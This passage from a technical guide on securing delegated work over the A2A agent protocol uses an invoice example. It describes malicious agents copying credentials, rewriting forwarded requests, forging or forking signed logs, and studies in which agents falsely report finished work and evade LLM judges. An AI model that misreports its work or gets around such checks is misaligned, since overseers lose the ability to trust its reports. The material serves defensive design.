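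The draft still lets an implementation, a credential issuer or an extension define an approval that covers later messages. The company should therefore write the stricter rule into its contract and, where possible, have the bank enforce it.

### Access that grows with each pause

An agent that cannot get broad access in one request may get it in several. Lotfi and colleagues include "auth scope amplification" among the eleven weaknesses they list and classify it as an elevation of privilege. They do not work through an example, but they note that a task can alternate between working and interrupted states without limit, which lets credentials accumulate.

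In the invoice task, the accounting agent might first ask to read the bank statement, to avoid paying an invoice twice. It might then ask for permission to pay 20,000 euros, and later another 20,000. Each request looks reasonable. A third request for 20,000 would also be below the limit of 50,000, but it would bring the total to 60,000.

The company should judge each request together with everything it has already granted. Let $A$ be the set of permissions that the company was willing to give when the task began, $G_i$ the permissions granted at pause $i$, and $m_i$ the amount approved at that pause. After $k$ pauses, the grants must satisfy

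$$G_1 \cup \dots \cup G_k \subseteq A \quad \text{and} \quad m_1 + \dots + m_k \le 50{,}000.$$

A program can check both conditions before the finance officer sees the request. The company should also withdraw each permission once the step that needed it ends, so that old permissions do not accumulate.

Two drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, would build limits of this kind into the authorisation system. Under *OAuth2.0 Ext. for Multi-Agent Collab* (2026), an agent in a group can never have broader permission than the group, and its permission includes a maximum number of uses. *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (2026) aims to bind each access token to a specific task and a declared purpose. Both drafts may change or lapse.

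### Identity lost across three agents

Requests are harder to judge when they come from further down a chain of agents. Lotfi and colleagues rank multi-hop identity loss as one of their two most severe findings. Their example has a user and three agents, and the middle agent is malicious. Here is the same example applied to the invoices.

1. The finance officer logs in to the company's agent and asks for the reconciliation.
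2. The company's agent delegates the task to the accounting agent and authenticates with its own credentials. The accounting agent knows which company is asking, but not which person.
3. The accounting agent passes the foreign-currency invoices to a second firm's agent, again under its own credentials. The second firm's agent knows only the accounting agent.
4. The second firm's agent needs access to a bank account, so it moves its task to auth-required. The accounting agent does the same with its task, and the company's agent passes the request to the officer.
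5. The officer sees a request that appears to come from the company's own agent. Nothing in the protocol proves which agent needs the access, or that the second firm asked for anything.
6. The officer obtains a credential from the bank, which knows no more about the chain. If the credential travels back in A2A messages, the accounting agent can copy it and use it later.

The status message might name the second firm, but the accounting agent can rewrite that text when it forwards the request, and it could even invent the request.

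Under the specification's default, credentials should go directly to the agent that needs them, which limits the damage. The specification also recommends that any credential sent through messages be usable only by the agent that originated the request. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this advice cannot be followed along a chain of agents, because the protocol does not identify the originating agent. They modelled the problem in TLA+, a language for describing systems precisely enough for a program to check them. The checker found a violation with A2A's existing protections and none after they added a signed record of the chain.

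Some commercial software puts credentials in messages. A gateway policy from MuleSoft checks the message for a second access token and returns auth-required if there is none. This may be acceptable between two parties that trust each other, but Ghumare warns that every agent in a longer chain can read the token.

Losing the user's identity also causes problems even when everyone is honest. Eon's engineers, writing for the Agentic AI Foundation, explain that a term such as "active customer" can mean different things to different teams. If an agent does not know who is asking, it answers as a generic service and may use the wrong definition. Eon's agent therefore reads its data catalogue with the user's token.

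### Binding a credential to its use

Anyone who holds an ordinary access token can use it. Lotfi and colleagues propose three changes that would make a stolen or misdirected token much less useful.

**Token exchange** records the chain of agents. An agent presents the token it received to an authorisation server, which issues a new one for the next step. The new token still names the finance officer as the person the agents act for and lists those agents in order, so the bank can see that the request came through the accounting agent. The record includes only agents that take part in the exchange, so the bank cannot tell from it whether the accounting agent has quietly given the work to someone else.

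**Audience restriction** names the service that may accept the token. If the token is for the company's bank, any other service should refuse it.

**Sender constraint** ties the token to a cryptographic key. With DPoP, the token contains a fingerprint of the agent's public key, and the agent signs a new proof with its private key for each request. Mutual TLS achieves something similar with the certificate that the agent presents when it connects. A thief who copies the token but not the key cannot use it. Sender constraint does not restrain a dishonest accounting agent to which the company has knowingly given access, because that agent has the key.

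To restrain that agent, a credential must also specify the action. *Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) suggests scopes that name an amount, a payee and a date, with tokens that last between 30 seconds and five minutes. AGNTCY's sample task-bound credential adds the chain of agents and a key fingerprint.

### One approval for 4,200 euros

Suppose that the company wants separate approval for any payment above 4,000 euros, and that one of the 930 matched invoices is for 4,200. The accounting agent moves the task to auth-required. At 11:20 the finance officer approves the payment in the bank's app, and the bank issues a signed token for that payment alone. Its contents, adapted from AGNTCY's sample with invented values, could look like this:

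```json
{
  "sub": "finance-officer@company.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "accounting-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "company-agent" }
  },
  "aud": "https://payments.bank.example",
  "cnf": { "jkt": "fingerprint-of-accounting-agent-key" },
  "jti": "approval-0042",
  "exp": 1796124300,
  "a2a": { "taskId": "task-7c2" },
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "payment",
    "actions": ["transfer"],
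    "amount": "4200.00",
    "currency": "EUR",
    "payee": "account-0417",
    "reference": "invoice-7731"
  }]
}
```

The `act` entries list the agents, starting with the current one. The `aud` entry names the bank, `cnf` holds the key fingerprint, `jti` is a unique number for the approval, and `exp` is 11:25 that day.

The bank first checks its own signature on the token and that `aud` names it. Let $F$ be the payment fields (action, amount, currency, payee and reference), and let $q_f$ and $a_f$ be the values of field $f$ in the request and in the approval. Let $k_q$ be the fingerprint of the key that signed the request and $k_a$ the one in the approval. The bank pays at time $t$ only if

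$$q_f = a_f \ \text{for every } f \in F, \quad k_q = k_a, \quad t < e, \quad n \notin U,$$

where $e$ is the expiry time, $n$ is the approval's number and $U$ is the set of numbers already used.

| Request | Bank's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 4,200 euros to account 0417 at 11:22 | Pay | Everything matches |
| 4,800 euros to the same account | Refuse | Different amount |
| 4,200 euros to another account | Refuse | Different payee |
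| Two payments of 2,100 euros | Refuse both | Different amount |
| A copy of the bank statement | Refuse | Different action |
| The approved payment from the second firm's agent | Refuse | Wrong key |
| The approved payment a second time at 11:23 | Refuse | Approval already used |
| The approved payment, first sent at 11:26 | Refuse | Approval expired |

The bank has to record the number and make the payment as one indivisible step, or two simultaneous requests could both pass. If its reply gets lost and the agent tries again, the bank should return the original result so that the agent doesn't report a successful payment as failed.

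The task identifier gives less protection than the other entries. The bank cannot see the A2A task, so it cannot tell whether the payment belongs to that task. The identifier mainly helps the company match the approval to its records afterwards.

These checks don't show whether the company owes the money. If the accounting agent wrongly reported a match for invoice 7731, the bank would still make exactly the payment the officer approved. The officer, or a program on the company's side, has to compare the invoice with the purchase order before approving it.

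AGNTCY's existing approval feature sends a notification that names the calling agent, the agent it called and the tool. For a payment, the approval screen also has to show the officer the amount and the payee, taken from the data that the bank will enforce and not from the agent's summary. AGNTCY argues that an approver should see the original objective too. This is useful background, but a bank cannot check a payment against it because it is ordinary prose.

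Until banks issue tokens like this one, the company can keep payment credentials away from the accounting agent by having the agent prepare the payments and the officer release them in the bank's app. Louck and colleagues propose a similar direct route between the user and the bank. In *Review of draft-rosenberg-oauth-aauth-00*, a discussion on the IETF's OAuth mailing list, Watson and Lombardo (2025) also preferred authenticating users through a separate channel to passing personal data through the agent. Ghumare notes that payment authorisation for purchases already runs in a separate layer beside A2A.

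### A signature that the task cannot proceed without

A2A lets an agent ask for approval but does not stop it from continuing without it. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter version for nuclear licensing, the Regulatory Context Protocol, which adds rules to A2A for exchanges between reactor developers and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

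Routine work, such as checking formats and cross-references, needs no human authorisation. An agent that lacks a fact moves the task to "input-required" and continues when the other side supplies it. Any legally binding act, such as a developer's formal submission or the regulator's formal request for more information, must pass through "auth-required", which here means that a named person has to sign it cryptographically. The agent sends the responsible official a summary of the proposed act, and the task cannot reach "completed" without the signature. If the official refuses, the task moves to "failed" with the reason.

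In the invoice task, the accounting agent asks its customer for authority, whereas in the nuclear proposal each organisation's agent waits for a person in its own organisation. A neutral host in the nuclear proposal carries all messages between the two sides and applies the signature rule, so neither side's agent can skip it. In the invoice task, the bank could enforce a signature rule by refusing any payment without the officer's signature.

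An official who reads only the agent's summary may sign a document that differs from it. The proposal gives every document a hash, so the signature could cover the exact text, but the official still has to read that text. Dave and colleagues demonstrated the protocol with a working pilot. Their time and cost figures are projections and do not measure how carefully officials would review what they sign.

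### Approval fatigue

Every control that depends on a person weakens as the number of requests grows. People who receive frequent requests begin to approve them without proper scrutiny, which Louck and colleagues call consent fatigue. An attacker can exploit this by hiding one harmful request among many harmless ones.

A record of a click is poor evidence that someone made a decision. Kadaboina previously worked at a consumer technology company where users had to accept each new version of the terms of service. The median time on the acceptance screen was under four seconds. The system could prove that a user had accepted a particular version, but not that anyone had read it. This is one developer's account of a single company, and people probably take more care over payments than over terms of service.

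In the invoice task, the officer would need almost eight hours to approve 930 payments one by one at 30 seconds each. At four seconds each, the approvals would take about an hour, but nobody can compare an invoice with a purchase order that quickly.

*OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows* (Peng, 2026), an August draft at the IETF, proposes that an agent collect all the permissions a workflow needs and request them together. This reduces interruptions, but the officer would have to grant payment access before the accounting agent had compared any invoices, without knowing the payees or the amounts.

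Louck and colleagues suggest a better compromise for payments, where one approval covers a limited series of related transactions. In their example, a traveller approves a hotel, a flight and a taxi together, and the token works only for those three payments. The company could do the same once the comparison is finished. The officer would approve a fixed list of 929 payments worth 42,000 euros, and the approval would contain a hash of the list. If the accounting agent changed one account number, the hash would no longer match and the bank would refuse the list. The payment of 4,200 euros would keep its own approval.

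An officer may still sign a long list carelessly, so the company's software should check each line against the company's own records and show the officer only the exceptions, such as large payments, new payees and changed account numbers. An attacker who knows the rules could keep each false payment small and familiar, but the total limit would still cap the loss. The company can test this arrangement by recording how long each decision takes and occasionally including a request the officer should refuse.

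## Keeping evidence that a remote agent cannot later change

Suppose in January the company discovers it paid a supplier for goods it never ordered. The company's copy of the reconciliation report lists the invoice as a match, but the accounting firm produces a report with the note "doubtful, check before paying" on the same invoice. Either side could have edited its own file, and the task record doesn't show which report the accounting agent sent in December.

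To convince an auditor or a judge, the company needs evidence that only the accounting firm could have produced. A digital signature provides this, because the firm makes it with a private key and anyone with the matching public key can check it. TLS protected the report in transit, but a recording of the traffic would not be enough, because both ends of a TLS connection hold the same session keys and either could have fabricated the recording.

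### What A2A signs

The A2A Protocol specification defines an optional signature for only one object, the Agent Card. According to *Card Signing*, documentation for the agent framework AG2, signing a card and verifying its signature are independent choices, so a firm may sign a card that no client ever verifies. Tasks, status updates, messages and artifacts have no signature field in the specification. An extension could put signatures in their `metadata` fields, but both parties would have to support it.

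A signed card protects the company before the task begins. Ghumare describes an attacker who copies a trusted card and changes only the web address, so that clients send their work to the attacker. Checking the signature exposes the change, but the signature does not cover what the agent reports later.

### How a signature covers JSON

A signature covers an exact sequence of bytes, while JSON allows many ways to write the same data. These two lines mean the same to a program but need different signatures:

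```json
{"state": "completed", "seq": 4}
{"seq":4,"state":"completed"}
```

The signer and the verifier therefore first convert the data to a canonical form, which is one agreed way of writing it. A2A uses the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, which sorts properties by name, removes optional spaces and sets one format for numbers and text. Given either line, the scheme produces the second one.

A2A then applies JSON Web Signature (JWS), a standard format for signing data. A protected header names the signing algorithm and the key. The signer encodes the header and the canonical card as plain text, joins them with a dot and signs the result. The client rebuilds this text from the card it received, leaving out the `signatures` field, and checks the signature against the result. The check fails if anyone has changed the card's content.

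The specification's rules on default values can mislead an implementer. Its section on canonical form keeps required fields, and optional fields that the agent set explicitly, even when they hold default values. The section's example keeps `"streaming": false` for that reason. The shorter list of verification steps, however, calls for removing properties with default values and includes no exceptions. A client that followed only this list would remove `"streaming": false` and reject an unaltered card.

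### Whose key to trust

A valid signature shows only that the holder of some key signed the card. The header may include a web address for the public key, but whoever made the card also chose that address. An impostor could sign a false card with its own key and link to that key, and the signature would be valid.

In an August IETF draft, *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, Farley (2026) calls a signature checked with a key from inside the signed object "strictly worse than no signature at all" because it gives false assurance. Verifiers should get the key from elsewhere, such as a domain whose certificate they have checked or a list their own operator maintains.

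A2A lets clients keep a store of trusted keys but does not define what qualifies a key for inclusion. Ghumare notes that no standard registry of agents exists, and that a client must decide separately whether to delegate work to the organisation behind a key. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a software vendor's article, also leaves the operator to decide which issuers to accept and what to do when a key is revoked.

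With a long-term partner, the company can settle these questions by contract. The contract should include a fingerprint of the accounting firm's public key and a procedure for replacing the key. It should also specify who bears the risk of key theft, because otherwise a firm that regrets a report can claim that someone stole its key. A workable rule is that every signature counts until the firm reports the theft. Two agents that find each other on the open web have no such contract, and A2A does not provide a substitute.

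### A signed log of task updates

Once the company knows the firm's key, the accounting agent can sign every state it reports. The design below is not part of A2A, so both firms would have to adopt it as an extension. Each entry contains the task identifier, a sequence number, the state, a digest (hash) of any artifact and the hash of the previous entry:

```json
{
  "taskId": "task-7c2",
  "seq": 2,
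  "state": "TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED",
  "artifactDigest": "9f31",
  "prev": "71c4"
}
```

Let $e_i$ be the content of entry $i$ apart from the previous hash, $H$ a hash function such as SHA-256 and $K$ the firm's private key. The agent computes

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i), \qquad \sigma_i = \mathrm{Sign}_K(h_i)$$

and sends the entry with $h_i$ and the signature $\sigma_i$. Each hash depends on the one before it, so $h_4$ fixes the content of all four entries. The starting value $h_0$ is the hash of the company's original request. This ties the log to the instructions and the limit of 50,000 euros.

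The agent should hash the canonical form of the whole JSON object rather than joined pieces of text, because joining "ab" and "c" gives the same result as joining "a" and "bc". If an entry covers several artifacts, the digest should cover a list of their names and individual hashes.

When an entry arrives, the company's monitor goes through these steps:

1. It checks that the task identifier is right and that the sequence number is one higher than the last.
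2. It checks that `prev` equals the last hash it stored, and recomputes $h_i$.
3. It verifies the signature with the public key from the contract.
4. It downloads the artifact, hashes it and compares the result with the digest.
5. It stores the entry, the signature and the artifact before it acts on the report.

The company receives a status update's metadata through streams and webhooks, but `GetTask` returns the task record and not past updates. The agent should therefore also keep the full log in the task's own metadata, where polling clients can find it.

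### Four entries and one alteration

In this short run, the agent attaches its comparison report when it asks for bank access, so the finance officer can read the report first. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters, while a real SHA-256 hash has 64.

| Entry | State | Artifact digest | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | working | none | 5a0e | 71c4 |
| 2 | auth-required | 9f31 (comparison report) | 71c4 | b82d |
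| 3 | working | none | b82d | 3e96 |
| 4 | completed | d407 (list of payments) | 3e96 | f15a |

In January, the firm replaces the comparison report with the version that calls the invoice doubtful. The new file has the digest c2d8, and hashing entry 2 with this digest gives 0b7f. Which checks fail depends on how much of the log the firm also changes.

| What the firm changes | What fails |
|---|---|
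| Only the file | The file's digest is c2d8, but entry 2 lists 9f31 |
| The file and the digest in entry 2 | The recomputed hash is 0b7f, not b82d |
| Also the hash of entry 2 | The old signature covers b82d, and entry 3 still refers to b82d |
| Also the signature on entry 2 | Entry 3 still refers to b82d |
| Everything from entry 2 onwards, with new signatures | Nothing inside the log, but it now ends in 68e3 instead of f15a |

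An outsider who breaks into the firm's database but lacks its private key cannot get past the third row. The firm has the key, so it can reach the last row and produce a flawless false log. The hash chain alone therefore does not protect the company from the firm, which writes the chain. The company also needs its own copy of f15a with the firm's signature, which the firm cannot alter or explain away.

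### Acknowledgements

Even with the signed entries, the company could claim that it never received the question about duplicate order numbers and blame the firm for the delay. To prevent this, the company signs an acknowledgement containing the task identifier, the sequence number, the hash and the time of receipt. Security engineers call the result non-repudiation, meaning that neither side can credibly deny its part in the exchange.

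| Evidence | What the accounting firm can still deny | What the company can still deny |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary A2A records | Sending the report, or its content | Receiving it |
| Signed entries | Only that it controlled its key at the time | Receiving them |
| Signed entries and acknowledgements | The same | Only that it controlled its own key at the time |

The acknowledgement should state that the company received the entry, not that it accepts the work. Otherwise an automatic reply to "completed" could be mistaken for approval of all 1,000 comparisons. The company should also sign its original request, so it cannot later claim to have set a lower limit.

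A completed A2A task accepts no further messages, so the final acknowledgement needs another route. The extension could define a separate web address for it, or the company could send a new message that refers to the old task.

One side always signs last, so the company could read the final entry and never confirm it. Acknowledging each acknowledgement doesn't solve this, because the last one still goes unacknowledged. The firm can limit unacknowledged entries to one by withholding each new entry until the company has acknowledged the previous one. It can lodge a copy of that remaining entry with a third party.

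### Two valid histories

The log still does not prevent equivocation. After entry 3, the accounting agent could write two versions of entry 4. It could send the company a list of 930 payments with the hash f15a, and send the company's auditor, who also has access to the task, a list of 900 with the hash a9c0. Both versions build correctly on 3e96 and carry valid signatures, so neither reader can find a fault alone. Comparing polls, streams and webhooks would not reveal the second version either.

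*Building Secure File Systems out of Byzantine Storage* (Mazières and Shasha, 2002) addressed this problem in data storage by introducing a property called fork consistency. Under this property, if a server hides even one of a user's changes from another user, those two users can never again see each other's changes. A single message between them can then expose the deception.

Li, Krohn and colleagues (2004), in *Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)*, built a network file system with this property. They explain it with a simplified version in which the server stores every read and write in order, and each user signs a new operation together with the entire history before it. Suppose user A changes a file and the server hides the change from user B:

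1. A has signed a history that ends with the change.
2. B reads the file, gets the old version and signs a history without the change.
3. Neither history is now the beginning of the other.
4. Each user's software accepts only a history that includes that user's own last operation. A therefore continues with the first history and B with the second.
5. If the server shows either user a later operation by the other, the signed histories conflict and the user detects the attack.

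Li and colleagues call this the strongest integrity possible without a trusted party online. Their working system replaces full histories with compact summaries. It ran about as fast as NFS, a standard network file system, sometimes faster and sometimes slower.

The guarantee is weaker for a delegated task. In SUNDR, users sign their own changes and the server only stores them, so the server cannot fabricate a change. The accounting agent both writes and stores the states, so it can fabricate any state. If it creates two versions of the log, however, it still cannot merge them, because that would require two different entries with the same hash.

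### Comparing the latest hashes

The company and its auditor can detect a fork by exchanging one short value. Let the company have $i$ entries and the auditor $j$, and let $k$ be the smaller number. They compare

$$h_k^{\text{company}} = h_k^{\text{auditor}}.$$

If the hashes match, all entries up to $k$ are the same. If they don't, the histories first differ at or before entry $k$. The two offices have to exchange the hashes through a channel that the accounting firm does not control, such as email.

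A mismatch can also prove that the holder of the firm's key broke a rule, because an honest agent signs only one entry for each sequence number of a task. The company and the auditor have this proof if they can produce two signed entries for task-7c2 that share sequence number 4 but have different hashes, f15a and a9c0. Anyone with the public key can verify this without trusting either reader or knowing which list is true, so it is much stronger evidence than the company's word against the firm's.

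The proof does not establish intent, because a server restored from an old backup might issue number 4 a second time, or two of the firm's programs might write an entry at the same time. The agent should therefore store each entry permanently before sending it, and correct any mistake by adding a new entry with the next number. The contract can treat any duplicate number as a breach, so nobody has to prove bad faith.

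Withholding entries is harder to prove. The agent could give the auditor only the first three entries, which form a valid log by themselves. As Farley points out, removing the newest records leaves every remaining link intact, and the newest record is often the one the operator wants to hide. A task log that ends in "working" is plainly unfinished, which gives the auditor some warning and a reason to ask the company for its latest hash.

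### Witnesses and transparency logs

Readers who never talk to each other need a third party to detect whether the server is showing them different versions. Li and colleagues suggest a "time stamp box", a trusted machine that updates one file through the server every five seconds. Users who see its latest update know that the server cannot have kept them on different versions for longer than that. A witness does a similar job for the invoice log by countersigning the latest hash and refusing to sign a second hash with the same number. It needs to see only the identifier, the number and the hash.

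A transparency log, which is a list that its operator can only add to, extends this to many firms. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), which the IETF published as a standards-track document in June, describes a general design called SCITT. A SCITT service checks a signed statement against its admission policy, adds it to the log and returns a signed receipt with proof that the statement is included. The authors compare this registration to notarisation. They concentrate on software supply chains but intend the design for other kinds of statement too.

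The proof is short because such logs usually arrange hashes in a Merkle tree. The service hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single root hash remains. To show that an entry is in the tree, the service supplies only the neighbouring hashes on the path to the root, which is about 20 hashes for a million entries.

If the contract requires the accounting firm to register every entry, the company and the auditor can both check that their version of entry 4 is in the log, and both would see any second version. The receipt also makes backdating harder, since an entry registered in January cannot pass as one from December.

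The log's operator could itself show different logs to different readers, which Birkholz and colleagues call equivocation. Auditors therefore have to compare the log's root hashes as well. Using the log still requires trust, but in a party with less interest in the invoices.

### Current proposals for agents

Several projects already attach signed records to A2A tasks. Bernstein's *Signed A2A message receipts* documents software that creates a signed receipt for every message it sends or receives. Each receipt covers the task identifier, direction, state, sequence number and a hash of the message, and records a fingerprint of the other agent's card key. These receipts are similar to the log described above. A company can introduce them without waiting for a change to A2A, but a receipt signed by the company's own software does not bind the accounting firm.

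PEAC, another receipt format, carries its receipts in the metadata of A2A's status object and is presented as requiring no protocol change. However, the released version 1.0 of A2A has no metadata field in that object, only in the status update event, the task, messages and artifacts. A receiver that follows the specification's advice to ignore unknown fields could discard the receipt, so implementers should check where it ends up.

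*Confidential Agent Messaging*, a July 2026 draft at the IETF, criticises existing protocols for giving no lasting proof of what a counterparty asserted. It proposes a signed message envelope with a stated purpose and an expiry date, sent through end-to-end encrypted sessions as an A2A extension. The encryption would also keep intermediaries from reading the messages, which A2A's ordinary connections do not.

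Other drafts define records of an agent's internal activity:

- *Agent Audit Trail* links records of an agent's actions and their outcomes in a hash chain but makes signatures optional. Without signatures, an operator can rebuild the chain and nobody can prove who wrote it.
- *Verifiable ACRs* (2026) covers conversations, tool calls and even reasoning traces. An accounting firm might keep such records for its own investigations but would hardly hand them to every client, since A2A exists partly to keep them private.
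- Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, would have the operator sign a record of each important action and an independent custodian register it. Emirdag argues that a log under the operator's sole control is open to changes by the operator.
- Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *Agent Auditing Architecture*, treat authorisation as something that changes over time and ask auditors to connect those changes across organisations. That would help reconstruct the chain from the company to the accounting agent and the second firm.

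Emirdag's split between operator and custodian suits the invoice case best, because neither the company nor the accounting firm would control the only trustworthy copy. Apart from the published SCITT architecture, the IETF documents here are drafts that may change or lapse, and Emirdag's draft expires on 15 October 2026. A company that needs evidence this year should choose a simple format and specify it in the contract.

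The overhead of signing should rarely determine whether to use it. An Ed25519 signature takes 64 bytes and a SHA-256 hash takes 32, so adding both to each of seven state reports would add 672 bytes in binary form. An ordinary processor can make thousands of these signatures per second. Farley recommends less than five milliseconds for checking an access policy, but that is a target, not a measurement of signing time. Storing artifacts and managing keys will take more resources than signing.

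### Recording where an answer came from

A signed state shows that the agent reported a result but not what the result is based on. In their account for the Agentic AI Foundation, Eon's engineers call this missing provenance the biggest gap they found. They wrote an A2A extension that sends an envelope of data context along with the text answer.

Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, proposes a more general extension in which the agent labels each claim as a measurement, an inference, an analogy or a citation, and adds what someone else needs to check it. A citation, for instance, includes the source's address, the quoted words and a hash of the source. For invoice 7731, the agent could cite the lines it compared in the invoice and the purchase order. The company's program could then fetch both documents, check their hashes and find the lines without using a language model.

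Checking an inference is less certain, because a language model that judged two differently worded product descriptions to mean the same thing might give another answer on a second run. Kadaboina accepts that an auditor can then use the record to replay the step but not to reproduce it exactly. A model checker explored 38,563 states of the proposal's life cycle and found no violation of its rules. It checked the order of events, such as whether a claim can appear before someone verifies it, but not whether the claims are accurate.

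The extension does not stop an agent from inventing a source at an address it controls. This is a bigger problem when the agent cites material that only it has seen than it is for the invoices, because the company has the original invoices and can compare their hashes with those in the claim.

### What signed entries leave open

A dishonest agent can still sign a false report. Agent Guild, which offers a signed envelope for A2A messages, acknowledges this limit in its documentation. The signature becomes useful once other evidence shows the report was false, because the firm can no longer claim to have reported something else.

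Farley also warns against treating a signed record that a policy allowed an action as proof that the action took place. The officer's approval of 4,200 euros does not show that the money was paid, so the company needs separate confirmation from the bank.

An entry can include that confirmation, but the company has to check the bank's signature with a key obtained from the bank. Farley requires the key to belong to someone outside the signer's control, because an agent could otherwise create a second key and confirm its own claims. The confirmation must also name the payment, so that an agent can't reuse a genuine confirmation of one payment for many others.

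A log also cannot reveal an event that the agent never recorded. If the agent sends a competitor copies of the invoices and doesn't log it, every sequence number will still be in order. The company might find an unreported payment on its bank statement, but it has no comparable record of who has read its data.

Evidence is useful only if someone can act on it. Two conflicting signatures from an anonymous agent prove misconduct, but the company cannot find the key's owner. The contract should tie the key to a legal entity, specify who decides a dispute and let the company hold back the fee until the dispute is decided. Someone also has to compare the hashes regularly, since a fork can last indefinitely if nobody looks for it. Disputes over the quality of the work are a separate matter and depend on what the parties agreed to count as complete.

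### Retention and privacy

The company has to keep the evidence itself because A2A lets a remote agent delete finished tasks and choose which messages to retain. It should store the signed entries exactly as they arrived, along with the acknowledgements, the artifacts, the signed Agent Card and any receipts from a transparency log. It also needs to keep the firm's old public keys so that it can still verify a signature from December in three years, even if the firm has replaced its key by then.

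The programs that run the task should not have access to these files. Farley notes that a signed count of the records gives little protection if it is stored with them, because whoever deletes the records can delete the count too. The company could keep a second copy under another department's control, in storage that does not allow changes. It should keep the evidence for as long as either side could bring a claim.

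Long retention conflicts with the aim of holding little personal data. Invoices may name sole traders and show their bank accounts. The log can omit these details because it needs only the digests, but a plain digest of a short value is easy to reverse. An amount below 50,000 euros has only five million possible values in cents, and a computer can hash them all in seconds.

The remedy is a salt, a random value that the agent hashes together with the data. Farley requires a separate salt of at least 16 bytes for each hidden field and combines the fields in a Merkle tree so that the holder can reveal one without the others. In a dispute over one invoice, the company could then keep the other 999 rows of the report private and show a judge only the invoice's row, its salt, and the hashes that link it to the signed root.

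Salts also make deletion easier. If the company must erase a supplier's details, it can delete the data and the salt and leave the digest in place. The log still passes its checks, and nobody can guess the deleted value from the digest. A lawyer would need to judge whether this satisfies data-protection law.

Nobody can withdraw an entry from a public transparency log, so only salted digests belong there. Even those reveal when the firm works and roughly how much it does. If that is sensitive, the firm can use a private log, or publish one root hash a day for all its clients' tasks. With a daily root, the company would have to wait for the next one to check that its entry was included.

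## Deciding whether a task reported as complete is complete

A task can pass every transition, access and signature check while the work is unfinished. When the accounting agent reports "completed", the company therefore keeps the task in a local state, "reported complete", until it has used sources the agent does not control to check the result against criteria both firms agreed on beforehand.

### How often agents wrongly report success

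In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files, for example in a security audit of a billing service. They compared each final answer with a log of what the agent had opened. Every set was small enough for the model to take in at once, and a file counted as opened if the agent saw a single line unique to it. Agents still left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final answer was misleading, usually because it claimed a full review and otherwise because it didn't mention that files were left unopened. Across models, this rate of misleading answers ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

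Runs that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for runs that opened every file. The invoice task resembles these tests because the agent has to go through many documents and account for all of them. But the researchers deliberately made the tests demanding because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce false claims, so 67.9% is not a rate for agents in general.

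Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 recorded runs of customer-service tasks, in which a program compared the final database with the correct one. Agents failed in 1,730 runs and claimed success in 616 of those. A requester needs a different figure, the share of success reports that are false. If the agents in all 8,146 successful runs also reported success, that share is

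$$\frac{616}{616 + 8146} \approx 7\%.$$

False claims made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result independently. This is consistent with the idea that agents' reports are more accurate when someone else can see the outcome, but Advani treats this only as a hypothesis because there was just one such setting, with 15 false claims.

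### Criteria written before the task starts

An instruction such as "Reconcile these invoices" does not define success. The company should include testable criteria in its first message, because once the task has been reported as complete, each side has a reason to read vague instructions in its own favour.

| Criterion | Source the agent does not control |
|---|---|
| The report has exactly one row for each of the 1,000 invoices | The company's invoice file |
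| Each match names a purchase-order line with the same supplier, quantity and price | The original invoices and orders |
| Each mismatch gives a reason | The same documents |
| The agent paid each matched invoice once and paid nothing else | The bank's records |
| Each payment went to the supplier's known account | The company's supplier file |
| The payments total at most 50,000 euros | The bank's records |

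The company and the firm should also agree on how many rows the company will check, how many honest errors it will tolerate and what happens to the fee if the work falls short. The firm needs a deadline for the company to accept or reject the work, or the company could keep the fee by never deciding.

When the report arrives, the company runs the cheapest checks first:

1. It saves the artifacts, withdraws bank access and holds the fee.
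2. A program counts the rows, compares the invoice numbers and adds up the amounts.
3. The program compares the reported payments with the bank's records.
4. Staff or a second program check a random sample of rows against the original documents.
5. The company accepts the work, disputes it or starts undoing its effects.

A2A has no state for the last step. A task can't move from completed to failed, so the company's verdict exists only in its own records and in whatever it sends to the firm.

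The company can reduce its risk by delegating the comparison and the payments as two tasks. It then accepts the comparison before any payment is made, so a false report in the first task wastes time instead of losing 46,200 euros.

### What each way of checking proves

The costs below assume that a clerk needs two minutes per invoice.

| Method | Cost | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
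| Recompute every row | About 33 hours | Which rows are right | Errors in the original documents |
| Check 60 random rows | 2 hours | A probable upper limit on the share of false rows | Rare false rows |
| Query the bank | Minutes | Which payments left the account, and to whom | Whether the company owed the money |
| Ask a second agent | Up to the price of the first run | That two agents agree | Mistakes that both make |
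| Attested execution | Special hardware and the firm's cooperation | Which program ran on which data | Whether the program judged correctly |

Delegating can still save work even if the company recomputes everything, because checking a match takes less work than finding one. The checker looks at one invoice and the order line that the agent named, whereas the agent had to search all the orders. A reported mismatch takes more work to check, because the checker has to search the orders again to confirm that none fits. With only 70 mismatches, the company can check them all.

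The company should query the bank with its own credentials, because a bank statement that the accounting agent forwards is only another report from the agent.

Asking a second agent to check whether a task is complete is less reliable than it sounds. Advani asked five language models to judge whether agents had completed their tasks, using several prompts. The score was the probability that a judge ranks a random false success as more suspicious than a random true one, so guessing scores 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification, and confident closing messages misled the judges. A simple classifier based on word statistics did better. When each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. However, half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and it needs new examples for each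 kind of work. A dishonest agent could also learn to avoid the wording that the classifier flags.

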